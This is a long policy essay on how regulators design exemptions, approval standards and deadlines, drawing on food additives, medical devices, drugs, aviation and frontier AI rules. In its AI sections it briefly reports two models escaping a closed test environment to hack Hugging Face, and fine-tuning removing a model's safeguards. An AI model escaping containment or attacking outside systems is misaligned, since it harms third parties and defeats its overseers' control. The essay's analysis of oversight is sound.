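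In 2022 the food-delivery company Daily Harvest recalled a lentil dish containing tara flour, which is made from the seeds of a Peruvian tree. Marler Blog's *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026), by a lawyer for many of the victims, recounts that the FDA received roughly 400 reports of illness, some of liver damage. Nearly 40 of the law firm's clients lost a gallbladder. The FDA asked for records showing that the company had judged the flour safe and received none. Nobody had filed a notice for the flour. In May 2024 the agency announced that tara flour did not meet the GRAS (generally recognized as safe) standard and was an unapproved additive (FDA, 2024).

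In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make GRAS notices compulsory, with a public inventory. The agency had long argued that compulsory notices would take too many resources, according to The National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). Its economists now estimate that the proposal would cost about $10.5 million a year (range $4.1 million to $24.6 million), mainly to industry. They did not put a dollar value on the benefits.

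Under the FDA's proposed GRAS rule, companies could still sell an ingredient before the agency had reviewed the notice. They could also keep selling it if they never filed one, and the omission would only raise the ingredient's priority for a later check. Mondaq's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) adds that more than 1,000 substances already on sale may qualify for a shorter filing that need not include the safety data. Marler Blog calls the proposal "progress, not prevention", because tara flour could have reached the same customers under it. Marler is a lawyer for victims and has an interest in stricter rules, but law firms that advise food companies describe the proposal in much the same way.

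The proposal may also change or fail. Comments close on 9 December 2026. A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply, according to The National Law Review's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026). AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026), another law firm's guide, predicts a court challenge, partly because the FDA wrote in 2016 that it had no express authority to require notices.

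### Rules for keeping an exemption honest

All three exemptions had written criteria. The device law defined similarity, the drilling exclusion had an exception for deep water, and the food law required public data and expert agreement. Without written criteria, nobody can show that a regulator has misapplied an exemption, but in these cases they were not enough. A designer also needs rules that require someone to check whether a product still meets the criteria.

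| Rule | Metal-on-metal hips | Macondo well | Tara flour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Existed, but tested likeness more than safety | Existed, but the agency did not apply the deepwater exception | Existed, but nobody checked them |
| Registration of exempt items | The FDA knew of the device; a register of patients would have helped more | No help, since the agency had the plan | Would have told the FDA that the flour was in use |
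| Random audit | Could have exposed the lack of clinical testing | Could have found deepwater wells in an outdated category | Could have found the missing safety file, if the flour had been registered |
| Expiry | Would have forced a fresh look at old predicates | Would have forced a review of a category from the 1980s | Little help with a new ingredient |
| Limit on accumulated change | The most useful rule here | Useful, if it counted changes in depth and technology | No help |
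| Recall into full review | Used, but years too late | Available but unused | Used two years after the illnesses |

Registration should come first, because a regulator can't audit or recall a product it doesn't know about. Registering takes the company little work, since it only has to say what the product is, why it is exempt and where the evidence is kept. The exemption should depend on registration, so that an unregistered product needs full approval. The FDA's food proposal lacks this condition, so a company with weak safety evidence would have good reason not to register.

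For hip implants, tracking what happened to patients helped more. Australia's national joint registry had identified the ASR hip implant's high failure rate by 2007, three years before the worldwide recall. The United States had no comparable national registry at the time.

A regulator can use random audits to check whether an exemption is working without reviewing everything it covers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 exempt products do not qualify. If the regulator audits 60 at random, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. It will find only three on average, so most of the bad products will stay on sale, but it will know that some exempt products don't qualify. The sample has to be random because if inspectors choose the products that already worry them, they will find more faults but won't learn how common faults are.

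Expiry should apply to the category as well as to each product in it. If a category lapses after, say, five years, the regulator has to justify it again with current evidence, which nobody did for deepwater drilling. But renewals create extra work. If 1,000 products each need renewal every five years, staff have to read 200 renewals a year, and they may begin to rubber-stamp those too. For low-risk products, renewing the category and auditing a sample of products is probably enough.

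To limit accumulated change, the regulator should compare each new product with the last version that had a full review, not with the one just before it. In the invented hip example, a rule that no model's failure rate may be more than 25% above that of the last fully tested model would stop the chain at the third step, when the rate reaches 4%. The company would first have to produce evidence good enough to reveal the increase, which is the expensive part of the rule.

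The regulator also needs the power to call any exempt item into full review, and someone must have a duty to use it. The Minerals Management Service could have taken BP's plan out of the excluded category, but its staff had 30 days and little reason to do so. Written triggers would be better, such as a serious injury, a new technology or a worst case above a set size. Any of these would end the exemption until someone gave written reasons for restoring it. A false alarm could cost a company months of sales, so the triggers should be few and the review quick.

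### Thresholds for AI models

California and the European Union have laws on the most capable AI models. Neither requires developers to get approval before release, but both use the amount of computation in training to determine which models and companies are covered. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives California's threshold as 10^26 FLOPs, with stricter duties for developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in most respects. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of California's.

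A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training begins, the regulator can check that estimate against spending on chips, and small companies can see that they fall outside the law. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no finding shows models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOPs. That number was a rough way to capture the next generation of models.

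The weakness of that method soon became visible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOPs. Reasoning models also do better on many tasks when they have more computing time to answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, made a similar argument about the EU's threshold and expected more companies to reach the frontier if raw scale came to matter less.

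How to count training computation is open to dispute. Developers train models on text that other models have written, and it is unclear whether the computation used to produce it should count. They also restart failed training runs from a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, so someone has to decide whether to count the lost computation. Two states could answer these questions differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

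A regulator could instead cover models that show a dangerous capability. This is closer to what the public cares about, but a developer could then escape the law by not looking for such capabilities. The EU combines the two approaches by treating its compute threshold as only a presumption. The authorities can waive the duties for a harmless model above the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a dangerous one below it. This is the most defensible of the current thresholds because officials can correct its mistakes in both directions. To do so, they need enough expertise and must hear about smaller models in time.

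### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that the United States has only five to ten frontier companies. A generalist official can follow spending more easily than changes in training methods, and the list of companies changes more slowly than the list of models.

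Their stronger argument is that some risks are not tied to any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training secret, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine two models that are harmless separately. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can quickly turn a safe product into a dangerous one. An AI service can become more dangerous after release because the developer keeps changing and running it, whereas a drug's maker does not usually do anything after shipment that makes the drug more dangerous.

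Spending also seems a better measure than revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product yet would escape California's stricter duties, while the spending rule would cover it.

A rule based on how much a company spends misses a small company that copies a leading model cheaply or finds a much more efficient way to train one. A large company might also avoid the rule by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, unless the law counts them together. The rule also doesn't determine which of a covered company's models need approval. A company such as Google makes many AI products, and fully reviewing all of them would recreate the problem that exemptions are meant to solve.

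A regulator could use both kinds of threshold. Spending could determine which companies must register their models, report incidents and admit inspectors. The regulator could then require those companies to get approval for any model that exceeds the last reviewed one by a set margin on tests of dangerous capabilities. The tests would be compulsory, so a company could not avoid review by declining to run them. To cover small developers that fall below the spending threshold, the regulator would need a power like the Commission's to designate individual models.

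### Updates and fine-tuned versions

AI developers update their models often, and customers fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of examples). Requiring approval for every update would delay security fixes and give reviewers hundreds of nearly identical files. But if updates were all exempt, a developer could get approval for a weak model and turn it into a strong one in small steps.

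The EU's code of practice, which many leading developers have signed, has a rule that resembles 510(k). Developers should normally have independent evaluators test a new model, but Kodama and Chen note that a model is exempt if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This exemption is sensible for a minor update. To prevent a chain of comparisons like the one behind the ASR hip, it should apply only when independent evaluators have tested the earlier model itself.

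California counts the computation used for later fine-tuning towards its threshold, which addresses growth that builds up over several updates. But even a small amount of training can make a model much less safe. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A limit on change therefore has to cover behaviour, with a short, fixed set of tests after each update and a full review when the results differ too much from those of the last reviewed version.

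### Models used only inside the company

The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This is reasonable because a researcher may train many experimental models in a week and throw most of them away, and few people outside the company can encounter them.

But a model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). A rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers may use an unsafe model to build or monitor later ones, so its faults could spread to them.

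California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state learns something about what companies are doing, but a quarterly summary can arrive well after an incident. A system patterned on drug trials would be better. A company could use a powerful model internally under an exemption, after notifying the regulator and accepting conditions on security and monitoring, and the regulator could order it to stop. The notice requirement should apply only to models above a capability threshold, or it would slow ordinary research for little benefit.

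### Open models

In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and change. According to the same article, officials told companies that the framework might include open models later.

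One argument for the exemption is that a voluntary US framework can't reach the Chinese companies that make many of the leading open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese models. Reviewing only American open models might slow them down and leave more of the market to China. Another argument is that publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it without the developer's permission.

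The main argument against exempting open models is that nobody can take back published weights. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after release, but thousands of people may already have copies of an open one. A power of recall, the last safeguard in any exemption, is almost worthless for open models, so any necessary checking has to happen before release. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* strongly favours open models but would still require them to pass independent risk evaluations first. It would also protect developers that release such models on a regular schedule from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

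The exemption for open models does little harm as long as they are much less capable than the closed models under review. It becomes hard to defend once an open model has the capabilities that subject closed models to review. A single capability threshold for open and closed models would still exempt most open models but cover any that reached it, at least those from American developers.

Outsiders can't tell how close any model is to the threshold. It is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework itself was still unpublished in September. Secrecy has some justification, because published hacking tests could help attackers, and developers might train their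 models to score just below the threshold. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that this may justify classifying the tests but not hiding how the programme works. The government could publish the categories it covers, the reasons for each exemption and the number of models it has exempted without revealing any test questions.

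## Setting up the approval decision and its deadline

For any product that isn't exempt, the designer of the approval process has to settle beforehand what happens if the evidence is thin or the reviewer runs out of time. The US drug law of 1938 handled missed deadlines badly. If the FDA did nothing for 60 days, an application took effect and the drug could go on sale. Frances Kelsey, who received the thalidomide application in September 1960, had to keep finding it incomplete, because each new submission restarted the 60 days. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the drug through without deciding anything. Congress removed this default in 1962, so a new drug now needs an actual decision.

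### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. With a new drug, the company loses, but with a dietary supplement the US public does, because since 1994 the FDA has had to show that a supplement is unsafe before it can remove it from the market. The agency did not ban supplements containing ephedra, a herbal stimulant, until 2004, after years of reports of heart attacks and strokes.

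The company should usually bear the burden of proof, because it has the product and can test it most cheaply. But the company then also chooses which results to show the regulator. If each trial has a 5% chance of favouring a useless drug, a company that runs ten trials has about a 40% chance of getting at least one good result to put in its application. Carpenter and Ezell point out that models of approval assume the regulator can see every test. Drug trials come close to this, because companies must notify the FDA before they start and outside hospitals do much of the work. Even so, a company may see trial records that the regulator does not. Companies that must prove safety should therefore also have to register each test in advance and report all the results.

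The law also has to specify what the company must prove. "Safe" is too vague for a reviewer to apply consistently. A claim that no more than 4% of hip implants will fail within five years is much better, because a reviewer can identify the evidence that would support it and a later investigator can check whether the reviewer asked for it.

### How a company decides what to submit

Companies stop far more drugs than regulators do. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Ting had reliable records on 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of them (16.7%) to the FDA, and had abandoned the rest or left their status unresolved. A company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply, but companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so the FDA's standard explains only part of this.

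Carpenter and Ting built a model of that choice. A company has a product of uncertain quality and knows more about it than the regulator does. The company can run up to two tests, at its own expense and in public view. At each point it can apply for approval, drop the product or run a remaining test. Both sides want good products to reach the market, but the regulator sets a higher bar.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the regulator wants an expected quality of at least 0.41. A company with a strong product privately estimates its quality at 0.40, and a company with a weak one at 0.30. Each estimate carries as much weight as ten earlier tests. One successful test raises the estimate to 0.45 for the strong product and 0.36 for the weak one. A second success raises the weak product's estimate to 0.42, just above the required 0.41. The regulator wants to approve the strong product after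 one success and the weak one only after two, but after one success she can't tell them apart.

Her decision then depends on who else is applying. If half the companies have strong products, the average product with one success has an expected quality of about 0.416, so she can approve them all. If only a quarter do, the average is 0.39 and she can't. She may then refuse just enough of the early applications that a company with a weak product gains nothing by skipping the second test, or she may refuse all of them so that every company runs the second test first. The same test result can lead to approval in one industry and refusal in another, even though both regulators use the evidence properly.

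The regulator can deter the worst products this way, but not those just below her standard, so the average approved product often barely meets it. If applying is expensive, she takes an application as a sign that the applicant is confident and approves more readily, so she makes more false approvals.

The model also predicts that false approvals after short testing will come mostly from firms that can test cheaply, usually large ones, and that this pattern will reverse after long testing. Carpenter and Ting checked this against later warnings and foreign withdrawals of FDA-approved drugs. When large firms' drugs had long development times, the more experienced firms did have fewer of them withdrawn abroad. The evidence on short testing is weak. One result was statistically significant in a group of 18 drugs but disappeared when they widened the group to 34.

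### Fixing the standard in advance

A regulator who hasn't committed to a standard can always ask for one more study. This can leave the public with fewer good products and less evidence, even though it looks rigorous. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) explain why in *Research and the Approval Process*, using a model in which test results arrive continuously and the company pays for them.

As test results come in, the company and the regulator revise the probability that the product is good. The company gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. It applies when the probability reaches the regulator's bar. It gives up when the probability has fallen so far that further testing would cost more than the remaining chance of approval is worth. A higher bar makes the company give up sooner, because the probability has to rise further to reach it.

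Suppose that approving a good product brings the public 1 unit of benefit and approving a bad one does 3 units of harm. A regulator who had to decide at once would approve any product with more than a 75% probability of being good. If she can demand more evidence at the company's expense, she will require a higher probability. Suppose she requires 95%, and companies that foresee this give up if the probability falls to 40%. For a product that starts at 50%, the chance of reaching 95% before 40% is (50 − 40) / (95 − 40), or about 18%. Out of 100 such products, she approves about 17 good ones and 1 bad one.

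Now suppose she announces a bar of 90% before testing starts and keeps to it, and companies give up only when the probability falls to 30%. The chance of approval rises to (50 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 33%. She approves about 30 good products and 3 bad ones. The public's net gain rises from 14.5 to 20, even with the extra bad products. The bars in this example are invented, but Henry and Ottaviani prove that a regulator who commits in advance chooses a lower bar than one who decides case by case, and that both she and the company are better off.

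They also find that if testing or delay is costly, a regulator who considers only patients may still set the bar too high for society as a whole. It can then be better to let the company decide when it has tested enough and make a single take-it-or-leave-it request. But if the product will sell at a high price, the company may keep testing a hopeless product for too long. A regulator who also counts the cost of research should then set a higher bar to discourage this.

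A fixed standard also helps anyone checking for a rubber stamp, because they can compare the decision with the standard. The FDA changed its standard while reviewing aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 it asked its outside advisers whether the trials showed that the drug slowed patients' decline, and almost none thought so. In June 2021 it approved the drug on a different ground, that it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain. *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran* objected that nobody had validated this measure as a sign of benefit and that the advisers had also raised significant safety risks. The FDA may have had good scientific reasons to change the standard, but it should have put the new question to its advisers before deciding.

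A regulator may not know enough about a new technology to write a lasting standard. She can still set a standard for each application before the company runs its main tests, and publish the reasons for any later change.

### Who recommends and who signs

In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, over her own reviewers' objections. The main trial had only 12 boys. Ellis Unger, who headed the office that had reviewed the drug, appealed, but Commissioner Robert Califf let her decision stand. The FDA published the internal memos explaining why the reviewers thought the evidence was inadequate and why Woodcock disagreed.

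The disagreement is on record only because the people who assessed the evidence were not the ones who signed the approval. If one official does both jobs, outsiders can't tell how much of the decision rests on the data and how much on what patients or politicians want. But when the jobs are divided, each official can leave the hard question to the other, so the reviewer's recommendation should be a clear yes or no.

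The manager responsible for meeting the deadline should not be the person who signs the approval. A missed deadline is visible the next day, but a bad approval may take years to show up, so a signer whose performance review depends on punctuality will worry more about being late than about being wrong.

### Approval in parts and in stages

A regulator that can only approve or reject a whole application has to refuse a product that is good for some users and bad for others. Partial approval avoids this. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and it can restrict a risky drug to certified hospitals. But US doctors may legally prescribe most approved drugs for other purposes, so limiting the uses on the label protects patients less than it seems to.

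Staged approval splits the decision into steps. US reactor developers have traditionally needed a permit to build and then a licence to operate, as Mark and Scher note. They suggest similar stages for AI, with separate approvals for training a model, releasing its weights and selling access to it. The regulator can stop a bad project early and ask for more evidence as the danger grows. But by the later stages a company may have spent so much that refusal becomes very hard. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because the county and state would not accept any evacuation plan. The government should have settled the evacuation question before construction began.

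### When the promised study does not arrive

Conditional approval lets a product go on sale before the company has finished proving that it works. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, which began in 1992, a drug for a serious disease can qualify if it improves a surrogate, such as tumour size or a blood marker, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Patients with no good alternative may get a useful drug years earlier, but the company then has to run and pay for a confirmatory trial that can only put its existing sales at risk.

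The FDA approved midodrine, a drug for low blood pressure on standing, in this way in 1996. By 2010 the agency still had no adequate proof that the drug benefited patients, so it proposed withdrawing approval. Patients and doctors who relied on midodrine objected, and the agency backed down. It had the legal power to enforce the condition, but doing so had become very hard once thousands of people were taking the drug.

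The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011, and in 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that about a third of those 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date.

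Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. The agency must set the trial's conditions, including a target completion date, by the date of approval, and the company must report on progress about every six months. Congress also created a faster withdrawal procedure and made it an offence not to pursue the trial with due diligence.

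The most useful of these changes is the power to require an early start to the trial, because it's easier to recruit patients while the trial is their only way to get the drug. But the FDA doesn't have to use this power, and an approval still continues if the company misses its date. The European Union makes its conditional approvals expire after a year unless the company renews them. This puts the burden on the company to justify keeping the approval, though a regulator can get used to granting renewals, and refusing one upsets the same patients as a withdrawal. A designer could combine the two approaches by requiring the trial to be under way before approval and making the approval expire soon after the results are due.

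### What happens when time runs out

A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses it. Each of the common rules rewards someone for delay.

| When time runs out | Example | Who may gain from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The product goes ahead | New US drugs from 1938 to 1962 | A company that sends a long, confusing file |
| The application counts as refused | English planning applications, where the applicant can then appeal | A regulator who wants to avoid giving reasons |
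| The regulator still has to decide | New US drugs today | A regulator who is short of staff |
| The clock stops while the company answers questions | European drug applications | A regulator who asks trivial questions to buy time |

Until 2016, a company in the United States could start producing a new industrial chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not acted within 90 days. Congress then required the EPA to make a finding on each chemical first. If the agency is late, it has to refund the company's fee, but it still has to decide. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the EPA usually missed the 90-day deadline. Approval by default had hidden a shortage of staff, which caused a backlog once the default was removed.

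Whether a regulator's silence should count as approval once the deadline passes depends on how much harm a bad product can do before anyone removes it. Suppose 100 applications are overdue and 10 are for unsafe products. Delaying a safe product by a month does 1 unit of harm to the public, and releasing an unsafe one does 20. Approving everything does 200 units of harm, and waiting does 90 a month. If the review would catch every unsafe product, waiting is better as long as the review takes no more than about two months. If each unsafe product did 200 units of harm, waiting would be better for almost two years. Approval by silence is therefore tolerable for a garden fence, but it is a very bad rule for anything that can do serious or irreversible harm.

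Treating a missed deadline as a refusal is safer than treating it as an approval, but it lets an agency turn down a company without ever considering its evidence. For most risky products, the best rule requires the agency to decide even after the deadline and to publish how late it is, and lets the company ask a court to order a decision. US courts can already order an agency to act when the law requires a specific action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, a guide to late rulemaking. The clock should stop only when the agency sends the company a written question about a particular gap in the evidence.

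### Do deadlines make approvals worse?

Most of the evidence on deadlines comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies agreed to pay fees for each application, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers. In return, it aimed to decide on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within 6. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that the standard time fell to 10 months in 1997. The FDA can miss these goals, and Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* reports that it began missing more of them after being very punctual for over a decade. But the fees depended on its performance, so the FDA could have lost tens of millions of dollars for staff if it had often run late.

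In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before the deadline had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because withdrawals are rare. FDA officials disputed the data. The agency also denied that deadline pressure was linked to safety problems, according to Pink Sheet's *Drug Review*.

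In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with more data, examining when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs from 1950 to 2008. After 1992, a priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as a similar drug in its fourth month. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. For standard drugs, the peak came at 12 months, then moved to 10 after the deadline did. The drop just after the 10-month deadline was not statistically significant, but the overall pattern is hard to explain unless the deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions.

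The effect on safety is less certain. Carpenter and colleagues compared 337 drugs that companies submitted from 1993 to 2006, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Odds ratios overstate the ratio of probabilities when an event is common. If 10% of other drugs get a black-box warning and 2% face a safety withdrawal, these ratios imply rates of about 27% and 12% for drugs approved near the deadline.

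Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last stage of review, when staff settle the label and the plan for managing known risks. A tired reviewer with two weeks left may judge correctly whether to approve but still write a poor warning.

But a drug with worrying data may take longer to review and also cause more trouble later, with or without a deadline. In *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply from FDA staff, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the 2012 study had left out obvious factors of this kind and that its data contained errors. When they cleaned the data and added such factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Carpenter and colleagues had tried to address part of this problem by comparing drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that had taken a similar time to approve before 1992, and the result held. The dispute is unresolved,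 partly because so few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons that moving a handful from one group to the other can change the answer.

Their sample also includes only approved drugs. A reviewer can also meet a deadline by sending the file back with questions, which carries less risk for the agency than approving it. Deadlines may therefore cause hurried refusals too, but nobody in this debate has measured whether they do.

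Patents allow a better comparison because the same examiner works under different time limits. US patent examiners get an average of about 19 hours per application, but each promotion reduces that time, and senior examiners get roughly half as much as new ones. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions in a 2017 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, rejected fewer applications and granted more patents, and the additional patents were below average in quality. Promotion can change an examiner in other ways, and a bad patent does less harm than a bad drug. Still, this is the best evidence that reviewers with too little time become more lenient, even without regulatory capture.

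### What delay costs

Before 1992, the FDA's critics complained mostly that it was slow. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, claimed that late approval of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, had led to more than 10,000 deaths a year in the United States. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible, but note that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method and say they know of no study confirming it. As an example of a mistaken approval, they cite an FDA scientist's estimate that the painkiller Vioxx caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. Both figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that late approvals and mistaken ones can do harm on a similar scale.

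Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Tomas Philipson and three other economists estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the user-fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 years, as an extreme upper limit. They derived the gains from drug sales, assuming that what people pay for a drug reflects what it does for them, which is doubtful when an insurer pays and the patient can't judge the drug. They also left out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Even so, the gap is large enough that the law probably did more good than harm.

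That doesn't settle whether the deadlines helped, because the law introduced them together with new funding. It was expected to raise about $300 million over five years and pay for 600 new examiners. Companies were glad to pay, since by the FDA's estimate an extra month on the market was worth about $10 million per drug. At that rate, a company would recover even the 2004 fee of $573,500 with less than two extra days of sales.

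Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued that more staff and less reliance on deadlines would make reviews just as fast without the added risk, as Psychiatric Times reported. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the patent evidence. A designer who has to choose should pay for reviewers before setting a short deadline. Fees make the agency depend on the industry for its budget, as critics of the law have complained. If the fee is due whatever the decision, and a refusal can't reduce the agency's budget, the most direct incentive to approve is gone.

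### Two fast tracks since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months, with an exception if the applicant is at fault for the delay. An application isn't approved automatically if the commission misses the deadline. Instead, the order enforces the deadline by capping the hourly fees the commission can charge. The commission gets most of its budget from fees, so a late review would cost it money. The order gives it until November 2026 to write the deadlines into final rules.

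In the first prominent case, the commission's staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27. The commissioners authorised construction in March 2026, though TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate. The review had started a year before the order, so the order can't be the only reason it went quickly. The order also required the commission to rewrite its rules and reorganise its staff, so if reviews get faster or weaker from now on, it will be difficult to tell which change was responsible.

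In June 2025 the FDA announced that a company with one of its new priority vouchers can expect a decision one to two months after its final submission, instead of the usual 10 to 12. The company must send the manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the rest, so part of the review happens before the one to two months begin. A team of specialists then discusses the application in a one-day meeting. The FDA can extend the time if the data are incomplete or the main trial's results are ambiguous, which is a sensible safeguard if reviewers feel free to use it.

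The first approval, in December 2025, was for a US-made version of an old antibiotic, so it is weak evidence of how well the system handles new drugs. In February 2026 the FDA refused bitopertin, a drug for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful, although its maker held a voucher. The drug lowered the chemical that causes the disease, but the FDA was not convinced that this let patients tolerate more light. In April it approved orforglipron, Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill, within two months of filing. The one refusal shows that a voucher doesn't guarantee approval, but it isn't enough to show that the reviews are as careful as before.

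The criteria for awarding vouchers include lower prices and manufacturing in the United States as well as medical need. These may be good aims, but before anyone has reviewed a drug, they give the government a reason to want it approved. The officials who award vouchers should have no part in the approval decision.

It will take years to learn from safety records whether the fast reviews are worse. Suppose 3% of ordinary new drugs are eventually withdrawn for safety reasons, and that rushed review triples the rate to 9%. Among 20 voucher drugs, there would still be a 15% chance of no withdrawals at the higher rate, and a 46% chance of at least one at the ordinary rate. The FDA could find out sooner by having a second team review a sample of the files again over the usual ten months. If that team regularly finds serious problems that the first one missed, the FDA could lengthen the reviews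 before many more patients take the drugs.

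## Relying on company staff and paid auditors

A regulator that can't hire enough reviewers may let others do some of the checking. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work it left to the aircraft industry. Companies also have experts that governments lack, and in AI the gap may be even wider. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

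Company staff and paid auditors usually depend on the company they check. An engineer who delays a certificate also delays her employer's sales, and an outside auditor who reports a violation may lose the client to a less strict auditor. A regulator that approves whatever they send will catch only the problems they are willing to report.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has used company employees to certify aircraft for decades. It once appointed them one by one, but a 2005 rule lets it authorise a manufacturer to select and manage them. They act for the agency while the company pays their salaries. An FAA office with about 45 staff oversaw Boeing's unit, which had about 1,500 members.

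In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX. It divided the work into certification plans, which set out how it would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first left 28 of 87 plans to Boeing's unit, and eventually 79 of 91.

The new aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without the pilots' command. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. One faulty sensor could set it off, and it could act again after the pilots corrected it.

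FAA test pilots heard about the low-speed version of MCAS, but the inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The officials who set training requirements agreed, without knowing how much stronger the system had become. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

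Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. A House committee reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but it found no sign that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

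The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

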